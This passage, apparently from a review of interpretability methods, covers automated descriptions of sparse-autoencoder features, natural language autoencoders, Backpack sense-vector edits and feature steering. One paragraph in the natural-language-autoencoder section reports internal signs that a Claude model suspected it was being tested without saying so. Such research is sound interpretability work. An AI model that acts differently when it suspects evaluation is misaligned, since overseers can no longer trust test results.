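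These scores can be high even for SAEs trained on randomly initialised models, so a high score does not prove that a feature reflects something the model learned. The scores also do not predict how useful a label is for steering. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several input-based scores correlate negatively with an intervention-based score.

### Descriptions based on the output

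Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore compared three sources of evidence for a description: the usual activating texts, vocabulary projection, and the change in the model's output when the feature is turned up. For vocabulary projection, they gave the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. To measure the change in output, they ran the model on 32 random prompts with the feature fixed at a high activation, averaged the change in each token's logit over all positions, and gave the explainer the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. Unlike vocabulary projection, this method includes what later layers do with the vector.

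They tested every description in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model continued three short openings, such as "I think", with the feature turned up to four different strengths, which gave twelve texts. The researchers made two more sets of twelve by turning up other features, chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then had to pick the set that matched the description, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

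For SAE features on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, descriptions written from activating texts passed the input test in 56.6% of cases but the output test in only 49.2%. Descriptions from vocabulary projection passed the output test in 56.5% of cases, and those from output changes in 54.9%. Descriptions written from activating texts plus the list of tokens from either of these methods passed the input test about 67% of the time. The best combined descriptions passed the output test about 66% of the time for residual-stream features and 45–50% of the time for features of feed-forward layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that combining methods improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests for Gemma 2.

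Evidence about a feature's output is surprisingly helpful in predicting its input. One reason may be that output tokens often name the same concept as the activating texts. Another may be that the descriptions are longer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got better results on the input test by giving the explainer all the raw data than by joining finished descriptions together. They suggest that a longer, more detailed description gives Gemini more chances to write a sentence with at least one activating token. If so, part of the gain comes from how the test works, not from a better account of the feature.

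For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a more elaborate procedure did better on the input test than the combination of all three methods. It writes several descriptions from activating texts and keeps the one with the best simulation score. Its descriptions passed in 89.8% of cases, compared with 86.2% for the combination and 85.6% for ordinary descriptions from activating texts. These figures do not show that neurons are easier to describe than SAE features. A neuron has some activation on almost any text, so even a meaningless description should pass about half the time, whereas a description of an SAE feature fails automatically if the feature stays at zero on all ten sentences.

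The two kinds of evidence can also complement each other. One feature was active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, while turning it up promoted the concept of war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions from activating texts and from vocabulary projection for 100 SAE features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and unrelated for 13%. For 23%, they covered different aspects that fitted together, and for another 23%, the output tokens expressed a more general concept than the texts did.

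Output tokens can also help to find activating texts for features that seem to have none. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 SAEs were "dead", meaning that no text in Neuronpedia's corpus activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated prompts from the tokens that such features promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the residual stream and 9% of those in feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one token. Such texts are unusual, so they show that a feature can be active, but not that it plays a part when the model processes ordinary sentences.

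### Looking for counterexamples before settling on a label

The original OpenAI team noticed that explanations tended to be too broad, and that it could raise scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the explanation after seeing their activations. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) as evidence that explanations of SAE features can also be too broad.

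SAGE, a system by Han and colleagues, searches for counterexamples in a loop. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten strongest examples and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and the system runs the text through the model being studied and measures the feature's activation. GPT-5 then accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries another text to find out why the first one failed. The loop ends when GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every explanation, or after a maximum number of rounds. If several explanations remain, the final description lists them all.

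SAGE's tests of two Neuronpedia labels included near misses that random texts would almost never supply. Neuronpedia labeled one feature of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", measured no activation on either, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". For a feature in Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia's label mentioned locks that coordinate parallel programs. SAGE confirmed that the feature was active on code with such locks in several programming languages and inactive on "He turned the lock on the door."

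Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten features from each of four layers in three models, using GPT-5 as the explainer for both. Generative accuracy, which measures how reliably new texts written from a description activate the feature, averaged 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia across the twelve layers. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well a description predicts activations on existing texts, averaged 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. The gap is much larger for generative accuracy, which tests something close to what SAGE already does in its loop. The sample of ten features per layer is also small.

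Generative accuracy, which Han and colleagues call a measure of causal validity, measures only how changes to the text affect the feature. They don't test how changing the feature affects the output, so a SAGE description may still mislead someone who wants to steer the model with that feature.

Multiple surviving explanations are useful when a feature has several meanings. PRISM, another method from 2025, was designed for such features and also gives each one several descriptions instead of a single label.

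### Reading the weights instead of texts

All these methods need a language model to write the description, and most need a corpus. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tried to do without either. They give each vocabulary item *w* two scores, one from the feature's encoder vector *r* and one from its decoder vector *d*:

$$\text{input score} = r \cdot e^{\text{in}}_w, \qquad \text{output score} = \mathrm{norm}(d) \cdot e_w$$

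Here *e*<sup>in</sup><sub>*w*</sub> is the token's input embedding and "norm" is the model's final normalisation. The input score estimates which tokens activate the feature, and the output score is ordinary vocabulary projection.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores of its top hundred tokens are concentrated on a few of them. On the output side, an average of 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three tests. These percentages depend on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer about two-thirds of the way up the model. The spelling test could also reject a feature with an obvious meaning, such as one that promotes "doctor", "nurse" and "surgeon". Some of the roughly three-quarters of features that failed may therefore have a meaning people could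 name.

The pattern across layers is more informative, and it varied little when Liu and Deng changed the output thresholds. In the Gemma models, the share of semantic features was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output-side share started near zero and rose to over 50% at the last layer, while the input-side share started high and became negligible after the first third. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input embeddings and output, whereas Llama uses separate ones. A researcher who looked only at promoted words in Llama's early layers would find almost nothing, although many of the features there respond to recognisable tokens.

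To test the output scores, Liu and Deng removed 100 semantic features per layer, one at a time, and measured the change in the logit of the token that each feature promoted most. They compared each change with the effect of removing a non-semantic feature of matched size that was active at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, with median changes of 0.8 to 7.1 logits for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones. Liu and Deng chose each token for its match with the semantic feature's vector, so some difference was expected, but the experiment shows that later layers usually did not cancel the effect.

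The weights can also reveal functions that no list of words would show. Liu and Deng multiply the decoder vector by the matrices that the next attention layer uses to compare positions. This shows whether an active feature changes what its position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to it. Such a feature may matter a great deal without promoting any recognisable word, and a description such as "mentions of dates" would miss its function.

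### Training a model to name decoder vectors

SAEVerbalizer, the method of Meng and colleagues, also avoids collecting texts for each new feature, but its output is ordinary language. They add a feature's decoder vector to the residual stream of a language model while it reads a fixed prompt asking for an explanation. If *h* is the residual stream at one position of the prompt, *n* the average length of these vectors and *v̂* the decoder vector scaled to length 1, the model continues with

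$$h' = h + \alpha \, n \, \hat{v}$$

where α is usually 0.2. They then fine-tune the layers above that point to write the feature's Neuronpedia label. After training, the model can explain a feature it has never seen from the vector alone.

They tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters. A judge model decided whether each new explanation agreed with Neuronpedia's. Without fine-tuning, the 27-billion-parameter model's explanations agreed for 1.6% of the features in the main test set. Fine-tuning on 1,500 labelled features raised this to 36.4%, and fine-tuning on 48,000 raised it to 52.3%. Results were worse in higher layers and in smaller models, and the 1-billion-parameter model never reached 20% on this set. The largest model also worked on a second SAE trained on the same layer, with 64.4% agreement on features from a set of vectors it had not seen in training.

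These figures cover only features whose Neuronpedia labels had passed a filter that excluded labels fitting the examples poorly, so the rate for all features could be lower. More fundamentally, as Meng and colleagues point out, agreement with Neuronpedia does not show that an explanation is correct, because Neuronpedia's labels are themselves guesses based on activating texts.

They argue that explanations from a decoder vector go deeper than explanations inferred from texts. The training data weaken this argument. The model receives the decoder vector, which the feature writes to the residual stream, but it learns to reproduce descriptions of what activates the encoder. It may therefore learn which inputs usually go with a given output direction, and make the same mistakes as Neuronpedia when a feature's inputs are not the usual ones for its output direction.

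Still, SAEVerbalizer sometimes improves on its source. Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer gave "forever", the most active token in all of the feature's top examples. It also gave sensible descriptions when two vectors were added. The sum of features for river names and overflowing produced "river overflow", and the sum of features for exhaustion and deadlines produced "deadlines and exhaustion". Reversing the sign of a vector for lessons learned gave "lesson plan", which is related to the original meaning but hardly its opposite. Meng and colleagues selected these examples, so they show what the method can do but not how often it does it.

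### Explanations good enough to rebuild an activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that needs no labels from Neuronpedia. Natural language autoencoders explain the whole residual stream at one position, which may combine many features, so they address a somewhat different problem from SAEVerbalizer.

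The method uses two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a text *z* of four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads only that text and produces a vector *ĥ*. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts from which the reconstructor can recover *h*, and trains the reconstructor to recover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

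$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

This objective does not require readable English. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text, and afterwards penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. To check for a hidden code, they tried paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French or shuffling their passages. Each change made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the explanations' ordinary meaning.

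Researchers can also edit an explanation to try to change the model's output. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The vector produced by changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation made odd answers more common than a random vector did. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme test because the edit did not mention odd numbers.

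The explanations usually get the theme of the text right, but their individual statements are much less reliable. They often contain false details, such as the name of a Korean king whom the text doesn't mention. Statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and checking specific hypotheses by other means.

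### Whether reconstruction makes an explanation true

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* says that researchers cannot check an explanation directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes. They therefore count an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this criterion tests whether a text identifies an activation, which a text can do while misdescribing the activation's function.

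They give the example of an explanation with two claims, that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged, and so might replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The second claim raises the score if it moves the reconstructed vector closer to the original, even if the claim is false.

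Joint training makes the problem worse than this example suggests. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "estimating the reader's social class" every time the model was about to soften bad news. The reconstructor would learn what the phrase stood for and recover the activation perfectly. The paraphrase test would not catch the error, because rewording a false statement doesn't change its meaning. Starting the training from Claude's summaries makes this less likely, but those summaries are guesses about what a model might be processing.

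Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already reported an experiment that partly answers this objection. They deleted single claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones did, so the score is somewhat related to truth. But the relationship was weak for individual claims, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

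Šekrst and Geld reply that all the deleted claims were about the input text, which identifies the activation, and none were about what the model was doing with that text. They also point out that removing a false but related claim lowered the score more than removing an unrelated one. A score that rewards closeness to the right activation would produce this ordering, since true claims about a text are usually the closest.

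A second answer is that Anthropic's researchers went beyond reconstruction and supported their case studies with steering, searches of the training data, or graphs of how SAE features affect one another. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but argue that such checks are hardest to find where they matter most. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the explanations to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote down this suspicion. The signs became more common when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing, and tended to become rarer when they made the test prompts more realistic.

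Šekrst and Geld agree that this shows that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They deny that it shows a belief about being tested, because a state that tracked only the artificial style of the prompts would respond the same way. Either state might help predict when a test will give unrepresentative results, but a claim that the model is hiding what it knows depends on which one the model has.

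Their proposed remedy builds on the rhyme experiment. A researcher edits the part of the explanation that describes the activation's function, then compares the reconstructions from the original and edited versions. If they are the same, the score is no evidence for that part, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If they differ, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes in the way the explanation implies. The change from "rewarded" to "penalized" passed this kind of test, but Šekrst and Geld note that it would also have passed if the activation represented the task's instructions rather than a belief about the reward.

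## Editing sense vectors to change topic, bias and facts

If a description of a sense vector is right, editing the vector should change the model's text as the description predicts. A Backpack suits this test because we know how each edit affects the logits. Hewitt and colleagues tried edits for topic, gender bias and facts on their 170-million-parameter Backpack, and they call these edits proofs of concept.

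### Steering towards a topic

The topic edit starts from a few topic words, such as "arts" and "culture". Every sense vector *c* in the model then gets the score

$$s(c) = \frac{\sum_{w \in \text{topic}} e_w \cdot c}{\max_u \, e_u \cdot c}$$

The numerator is the sum of the sense's scores for the topic words, and the denominator is the sense's highest score for any vocabulary item. For a one-word topic such as "sports", *s* is 1 if "sports" comes first in the sense's word list and lower otherwise.

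Hewitt and colleagues rank all 804,112 sense vectors by this score and multiply each contextualisation weight by a factor δ that depends on the rank:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, \delta_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

At the strongest setting, the weight multiplier δ starts at 3.3 for the top fifth of senses, 3 for the next fifth and 1 for the rest. The method can triple the weights of more than 320,000 senses, most of which probably have little to do with the topic, so its success would be weak evidence about what any one of them encodes. Multipliers below 1 would suppress a topic, which is one way to try to reduce toxicity.

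To stop the model from repeating itself, the factor shrinks towards 1 as the topic appears. For each sense, the program adds up its positive scores for the words generated so far. Calling this total *a*, it computes

$$b = \sigma(6 - f a)\,\frac{1+j}{100}, \qquad \delta' = b\,\delta + (1-b)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which lies between 0 and 1, *j* is the position of the sense's word in the generated text, and *f* is 7.5 divided by the largest δ. (The published formula ends in 1 − *a*, but the accompanying text describes an average weighted by *b*, which requires 1 − *b*.) At the strongest setting, a top-ranked sense of the fiftieth token has a factor of about 2.15 while *a* is zero, and about 1.6 once *a* reaches 2.6. Any generated word with a positive score adds to *a*, whether or not it belongs to the topic, so the boost can also fade in a text that never reaches the topic.

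For comparison, Hewitt and colleagues used Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), a slower method from 2019 that uses gradients to steer an ordinary transformer. They generated 500 texts for each of 17 topics at each strength. They counted a text as on topic if a classifier gave the intended topic a probability above 0.5.

| Model and setting | Texts on topic | Frequency of topic words | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
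| Transformer, unmodified | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.95 |
| Transformer, PPLM, step size 0.04 | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.81 |
| Transformer, PPLM, step size 0.06 | 37.7% | 12.3% | 0.41 |
| Transformer, PPLM, step size 0.07 | 40.8% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Backpack, unmodified | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, strength 2 | 24.3% | 1.5% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strength 3 | 35.3% | 3.5% | 0.83 |

When about 24% of texts are on topic, the Backpack has a higher MAUVE score than PPLM, and the gap is much larger at around 35%. PPLM can put more texts on topic, but much of its output then no longer resembles human text. PPLM also relies more on the topic words themselves, whereas the Backpack seems to bring in related vocabulary.

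Even at its strongest, though, the Backpack method misses the topic in nearly two thirds of texts. The MAUVE scores are also higher than they would be for a single topic, because Hewitt and colleagues pooled the texts for all 17 topics before comparing them with web text. They did not try the simpler method of raising the logits of the topic words directly, so it is unclear how much the sense vectors contribute.

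Chen and Kim found a flaw in the formula. If the factors grow without limit, the model ends up giving all the probability to a single word, when it should approach the distribution that the boosted senses favour. For example, suppose one word leads another by 1 logit, which makes it 2.7 times as likely. If every sense behind that lead gets a factor of 3.3, the first word becomes 27 times as likely, although nothing about the topic has changed. Chen and Kim therefore divide the sum by the root mean square of the factors:

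$$o_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{j,\ell}\delta_{\ell i j}^2}} \sum_{j,\ell} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, \delta_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

With this correction, the share of on-topic texts rose from 24.3% to 30.8% at strength 2 and from 35.3% to 42.8% at strength 3. The frequency of topic words also rose from 3.5% to 4.8% at strength 3.

The correction divides every logit at a given position by the same number, which has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature and flattens the distribution. It doesn't change the balance between boosted and other senses, so the gain came from how Chen and Kim sampled from the edited model, not from a better choice of senses. Flatter sampling can also make text less coherent, and they didn't compute MAUVE because of technical problems and lack of time. They also report using 21 topics, but their figures for the original method match the published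 results for 17, so the comparison may not be exact.

Sun and Hewitt tried a smaller edit in Chinese. The word for "beach" combines a character for "sand" with one for "shore". When they multiplied the senses of the first character by four, while keeping the word's total contribution constant, the character for "particle" became 1.74 times as likely and the one for "sea" 0.62 times as likely. Multiplying the senses of the second character instead made "particle" 0.55 times as likely and "sea" 1.24 times as likely. This edit shifts the emphasis within one word, and it shows more clearly than the topic edit which vectors caused the change.

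### Turning down a gender stereotype

Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession words raises or lowers the scores of pronouns according to the profession's gender stereotype. Sense 10 of "nurse" gives "She" a score of 11.6 and "himself" a score of −13.4. For "developer", the strongest scores they print are all negative, including −15.3 for "She" and −15.1 for "herself".

They took 40 profession words from WinoBias, a standard test of gender bias, and put each into 13 short prompts such as "My CEO said that". For each prompt *x*, they divided the probability of the likelier pronoun by that of the other and averaged the results:

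$$\text{bias ratio} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\left[\max\left(\frac{p(\text{he} \mid x)}{p(\text{she} \mid x)}, \frac{p(\text{she} \mid x)}{p(\text{he} \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

An unbiased model would score 1. One edit set sense 10 of the profession word to zero. Another scaled that sense by the factor that worked best for each profession on a separate set of five prompts. The transformer edit estimated a gender direction by subtracting the embedding of "she" from that of "he", then removed that direction from the profession word's embedding, either completely or by a fitted amount.

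| Model and edit | Bias ratio | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unmodified | 7.02 | |
| Transformer, gender direction removed | 6.72 | 5% |
| Transformer, fitted removal | 7.02 | 0% |
| Backpack, unmodified | 4.34 | |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 | 44% |
| Backpack, sense 10 scaled by a fitted factor | 2.16 | 65% |

The percentages measure the reduction in the ratio's excess over 1. Removing sense 10 lowers this excess by 44%, from 3.34 to 1.88, but lowers the full ratio by only a third. Even with fitted scaling, the average ratio is above 2. A few strongly biased professions can also greatly affect the score because it is an average of ratios.

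The result shows that sense 10 carries a substantial part of the stereotype. The rest may come from other senses of the profession word or from the contextualisation weights. Editing the senses of "nurse" cannot remove any bias that comes from the weights, because the transformer that computes them still receives the word "nurse" and can make "she" more likely by shifting weight among the senses of other words, much as the weight on "the" carries information about grammatical number.

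The test was narrow because each prompt contained one profession and no other clue to the person's gender, and the fitted factors were tested on new sentences but not on new professions. One of the 40 nouns is "construction", presumably short for "construction worker", giving prompts such as "My construction said that". Hewitt and colleagues report that the edit made "they" slightly more likely relative to "he" and "she", and show how it changed the most likely next words after one prompt about a nurse. They give no measure of its effect on other text, although sense 10 of "nurse" also strongly promotes "professional". The transformer was also a weak comparison, because its later layers can use the word "nurse" to recover whatever the edit removed from the embedding.

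Sun and Hewitt applied the same idea to Chinese characters. Removing sense 15 from one character of a word lowered the bias ratio from 58.1 to 21.3 for "soldier" and from 23.6 to 9.5 for "police", but only from 4.9 to 4.1 for "actor". Removing it from both characters worked less well.

They first identified sense 3 as the main source of bias by comparing scores for "he" and "she". Reducing sense 3 helped with "police" but not with the other words. They suggest that gender information may be spread over several senses, perhaps because the model was too small or not trained for long enough. Editing the sense index that encodes a stereotype for some words may therefore not work for others.

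### Making the MacBook an HP product

The third edit changes the vectors themselves. The aim is that wherever "MacBook" would have made "Apple" more likely, it now makes "HP" more likely. Let *c* be a sense vector of "MacBook", *r* the row of the output matrix for "Apple", and *a* the row for "HP". The sense adds *c* · *r* to the score of "Apple", and the part of *c* responsible for this is its component along *r*. Subtracting that component gives

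$$c - \frac{c \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\, r$$

which has a score of zero for "Apple". The edit then adds a multiple of *a*, rescaled to allow for the different lengths of *a* and *r*:

$$\tilde{c} = c + \frac{c \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\left(\frac{a}{\varphi} - r\right), \qquad \varphi = \frac{\|a\|^2}{\|r\|^2}$$

Multiplying the new vector by *r* and by *a* gives the two new scores:

$$\tilde{c} \cdot r = (c \cdot r)\,\frac{a \cdot r}{\|a\|^2}, \qquad \tilde{c} \cdot a = c \cdot a + c \cdot r - (c \cdot r)\,\frac{a \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}$$

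If *a* and *r* are perpendicular (*a* · *r* = 0), the edit lowers the score of "Apple" to zero and raises the score of "HP" by the amount "Apple" loses. For example, let *r* = (2, 0), *a* = (0, 1) and *c* = (3, 1). Before the edit, "Apple" scores 6 and "HP" scores 1. The edited vector is (0, 7), which gives "Apple" 0 and "HP" 7.

However, the rows for two computer companies are unlikely to be perpendicular. If they had equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.3, "Apple" would keep 30% of its score and "HP" would gain the other 70%.

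The formula printed in the paper divides by the squared length of a sense vector of "Apple" instead of ‖*r*‖². This must be a misprint, because the text describes a projection that removes the direction of Apple's embedding, and only dividing by ‖*r*‖² does that. If the sense vector were twice as long as the embedding, the printed formula would remove only a quarter of Apple's score in the perpendicular case.

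The evidence for this edit is three samples, with no success rate and no comparison with another method. In one sample, the model continues a prompt about Tom Brady's role by placing him on the Colts instead of the Patriots, as intended. One of the two MacBook samples is less convincing. It begins "The MacBook is best known for its form factor, but HP has continued", which makes HP sound like a competitor. The edit associated "MacBook" with HP, but that is not the same as making the model treat HP as the manufacturer.

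The edit changes what "MacBook" contributes to later predictions but leaves the senses of "Apple" unchanged, so a text that mentions Apple can still lead the model to write "MacBook". Because the edit adds and subtracts whole directions, it also changes the scores of every word whose row resembles that of "Apple" or "HP".

### Changing the number of a verb

Chen and Kim's experiment with sense 5 of "the" is another successful edit. Larger factors favoured singular verbs, and smaller ones favoured plural verbs. But the edit could not fix verb agreement in general, because scaling the sense up helps sentences with singular subjects and harms those with plural ones. A global edit is useful only if the behaviour is wrong wherever it occurs, as with the stereotype about nurses.

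Other senses of "the" had weaker effects. Sense 10 of "and" had a strong effect in the simpler sentences, but reweighting the senses of the subject noun had very little effect. The sense to edit may therefore belong to a different word from the one you would expect from grammar.

The negative factors in this experiment reversed the direction of the sense's effect, which the contextualisation weights of an ordinary Backpack cannot do. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) introduces a version with signed weights, so the context can also reverse a sense's effect. Scaling a sense vector in such a model could therefore favour singular verbs in one text and plural verbs in another.

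### Letting training choose and edit the senses

In these experiments, researchers chose the senses and designed the edits by hand. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, automated both steps. Their method, sense finetuning, starts from one simple example of each desired change, such as "The capital of Nauru is Yaren". It scores every sense *c* by

$$\text{importance}(c) = \sum_{t} \alpha_{tc} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[\sum_{t} \alpha_{tc}\Big]$$

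The first term is the weight that the sense receives while the model predicts the target words, here the tokens of "Yaren". The second is the average weight it receives in ordinary text, multiplied by a constant λ, usually 1,000. For each example, the method picks the five to twelve highest-scoring senses, trains their vectors and freezes nearly everything else.

When the goal is to make a word *y* more likely, each training step moves a sense vector in the direction

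$$\alpha_{tc}\Big(e_y - \sum_w p(w)\, e_w\Big)$$

which is the target word's row minus the average row under the model's current prediction. In the Nauru example, the method selected senses of "aur", a fragment of the country's name, and training raised their scores for "Y" and "aren", the two tokens of "Yaren".

The selection formula uses only weights and ignores the words that a sense promotes. A successful edit therefore shows that the sense was a good place to store the new information, not that it encoded anything about capitals beforehand. Removing sense 10 gives better evidence about what a vector means.

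Hewitt and colleagues tested the edited models on harder texts than the training examples. For example, to count as a success, a model had to give the right capital a probability of at least 20%, or keep the probabilities of "he" and "she" within a factor of 1.5 of each other. They also limited how much the model's loss on general web text could rise. To check for side effects, they used "hard negatives", which are texts where the edit should not apply, such as a paragraph about another city in the same country. The following table shows the results for sense finetuning.

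| Task | Success before | Gain in points, loss up by at most 0.001% | Gain in points, loss up by at most 0.1% | Increase in loss on hard negatives at the 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding stereotypes | 76.3% | 1.9 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Capitals | 9.9% | 2.6 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Chief executives | 3.1% | 1.6 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| Pronouns for professions | 9.2% | 12.0 | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| Agreement of rare verbs | 56.4% | 10.6 | 16.4 | 5.4 |
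| Recent people and events | 23.0% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Average | 29.6% | 4.8 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

At the strictest limit, finetuning the whole Backpack gained 0.3 points on average, and LoRA, a common method that trains a small correction to selected matrices, gained 0.1. At the loosest limit, full finetuning gained 5.7 points and LoRA gained 3.4, so sense finetuning has the greatest advantage when the rest of the model can change very little.

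More than three quarters of the average gain at the strictest limit comes from pronouns and verb agreement, where the model only has to choose between two forms. Performance on facts improved much less, and even with the loosest limit, the edited model passed fewer than one in five tests on capitals.

MEMIT, which edits the feed-forward layers of transformers, gained 21 points on capitals in a model with 6.9 billion parameters at an intermediate limit of 0.01%. That result required specifying which words in the example named the country, and without that information MEMIT gained only 2.7 points. Sense finetuning, which did not use that information, gained 4.3 points at the same limit, though in a much smaller model.

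*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes sense finetuning as making localised changes without broadly disrupting the model. The results on the hard negatives support this at the strictest limit, where the average drop in performance was close to zero, but not at the loosest. For example, the edits against stereotypes made the model worse at predicting definitions of the groups concerned. The pronoun edits caused no measurable drop at any limit. In their hard negatives, a pronoun had already established the person's gender, and the model could still copy it.

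### Using an edited Backpack to correct a larger model

Hewitt and colleagues also used the small Backpack to correct GPT-J, which has no sense vectors. They ran the Backpack before and after finetuning, took the difference between its log-probabilities, and added it to those of GPT-J:

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(w) = \log p_{\text{GPT-J}}(w) + \beta\,\big(\log p_{\text{edited}}(w) - \log p_{\text{original}}(w)\big) + \text{constant}$$

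They set β as close to 1 as the limit on loss allowed. If the edited Backpack makes "Yaren" more likely in some context, GPT-J becomes more likely to write it there too. The two models must share a vocabulary, as these do. Running both versions of the Backpack takes little more computation than running one, because finetuning the senses leaves the contextualisation weights unchanged and the program can reuse them.

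With the strictest limit, the Backpack correction raised GPT-J's average success rate by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for LoRA and no gain for full finetuning. At the intermediate limit, LoRA was slightly ahead, with 6.1 points against 5.6. At the loosest, full finetuning gained 11.5 points and the Backpack correction 8.3. The Backpack also had the advantage of a larger search for good training settings, with 25 configurations per task, compared with 10 for each method of finetuning GPT-J. Hewitt and colleagues stress that the results depend heavily on this search.

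Researchers could avoid this detour if they could turn an existing transformer into a Backpack. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) reports attempts to do this with SmolLM2-360M using continued training, distillation from the original model, and versions with most of the network frozen. The conversions produced sense vectors but made the models much worse at predicting text. The paper attributes this to the requirement that every prediction be a weighted sum of sense vectors, but acknowledges that it has not proved conversion impossible.

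## Steering ordinary transformers with single features

The best-known case of steering with a single feature comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic described a Claude 3 Sonnet feature that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed its activation at a high value, the model brought the bridge into answers on other subjects. Later experiments have tried to find out how often such steering works and what we can learn from it about the feature, since one case can't establish either.

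### Adding, fixing and removing a feature

Researchers steer with an SAE feature by changing the residual stream at the layer where they trained the SAE. Let *x* be the residual stream at one position, *z* the feature's activation there and *d* its decoder vector. The simplest operation adds a multiple of the decoder vector:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does this for every token the model generates, always with α = 5. A negative α pushes the model away from whatever the vector promotes.

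The second operation fixes the activation at a chosen value, which researchers call clamping. *Steering LLMs?* follows Templeton and colleagues' procedure. It runs the SAE, replaces *z* with α, decodes the result and adds back the part of *x* that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, which leaves

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z)\,d$$

Removing the feature is the same operation with α = 0, so it subtracts *zd*. The table below compares the operations at two positions, one where the feature is inactive and one where its activation is 4.

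| Operation | Change where *z* = 0 | Change where *z* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10 | +10*d* | +10*d* |
| Fix at 10 | +10*d* | +6*d* |
| Remove | none | −4*d* |
| Subtract 10 | −10*d* | −10*d* |

Removing a feature has an effect only where the feature was active, whereas subtracting a constant amount of it steers the model away from the feature's words everywhere, even in unrelated text.

Some implementations don't add the reconstruction error back. Arad and colleagues, for example, pass the changed activations through the decoder and let the model continue from the result. The model then runs on an imperfect copy of its own activations, which may cause some of the damage to the text.

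### Choosing the layer and the strength

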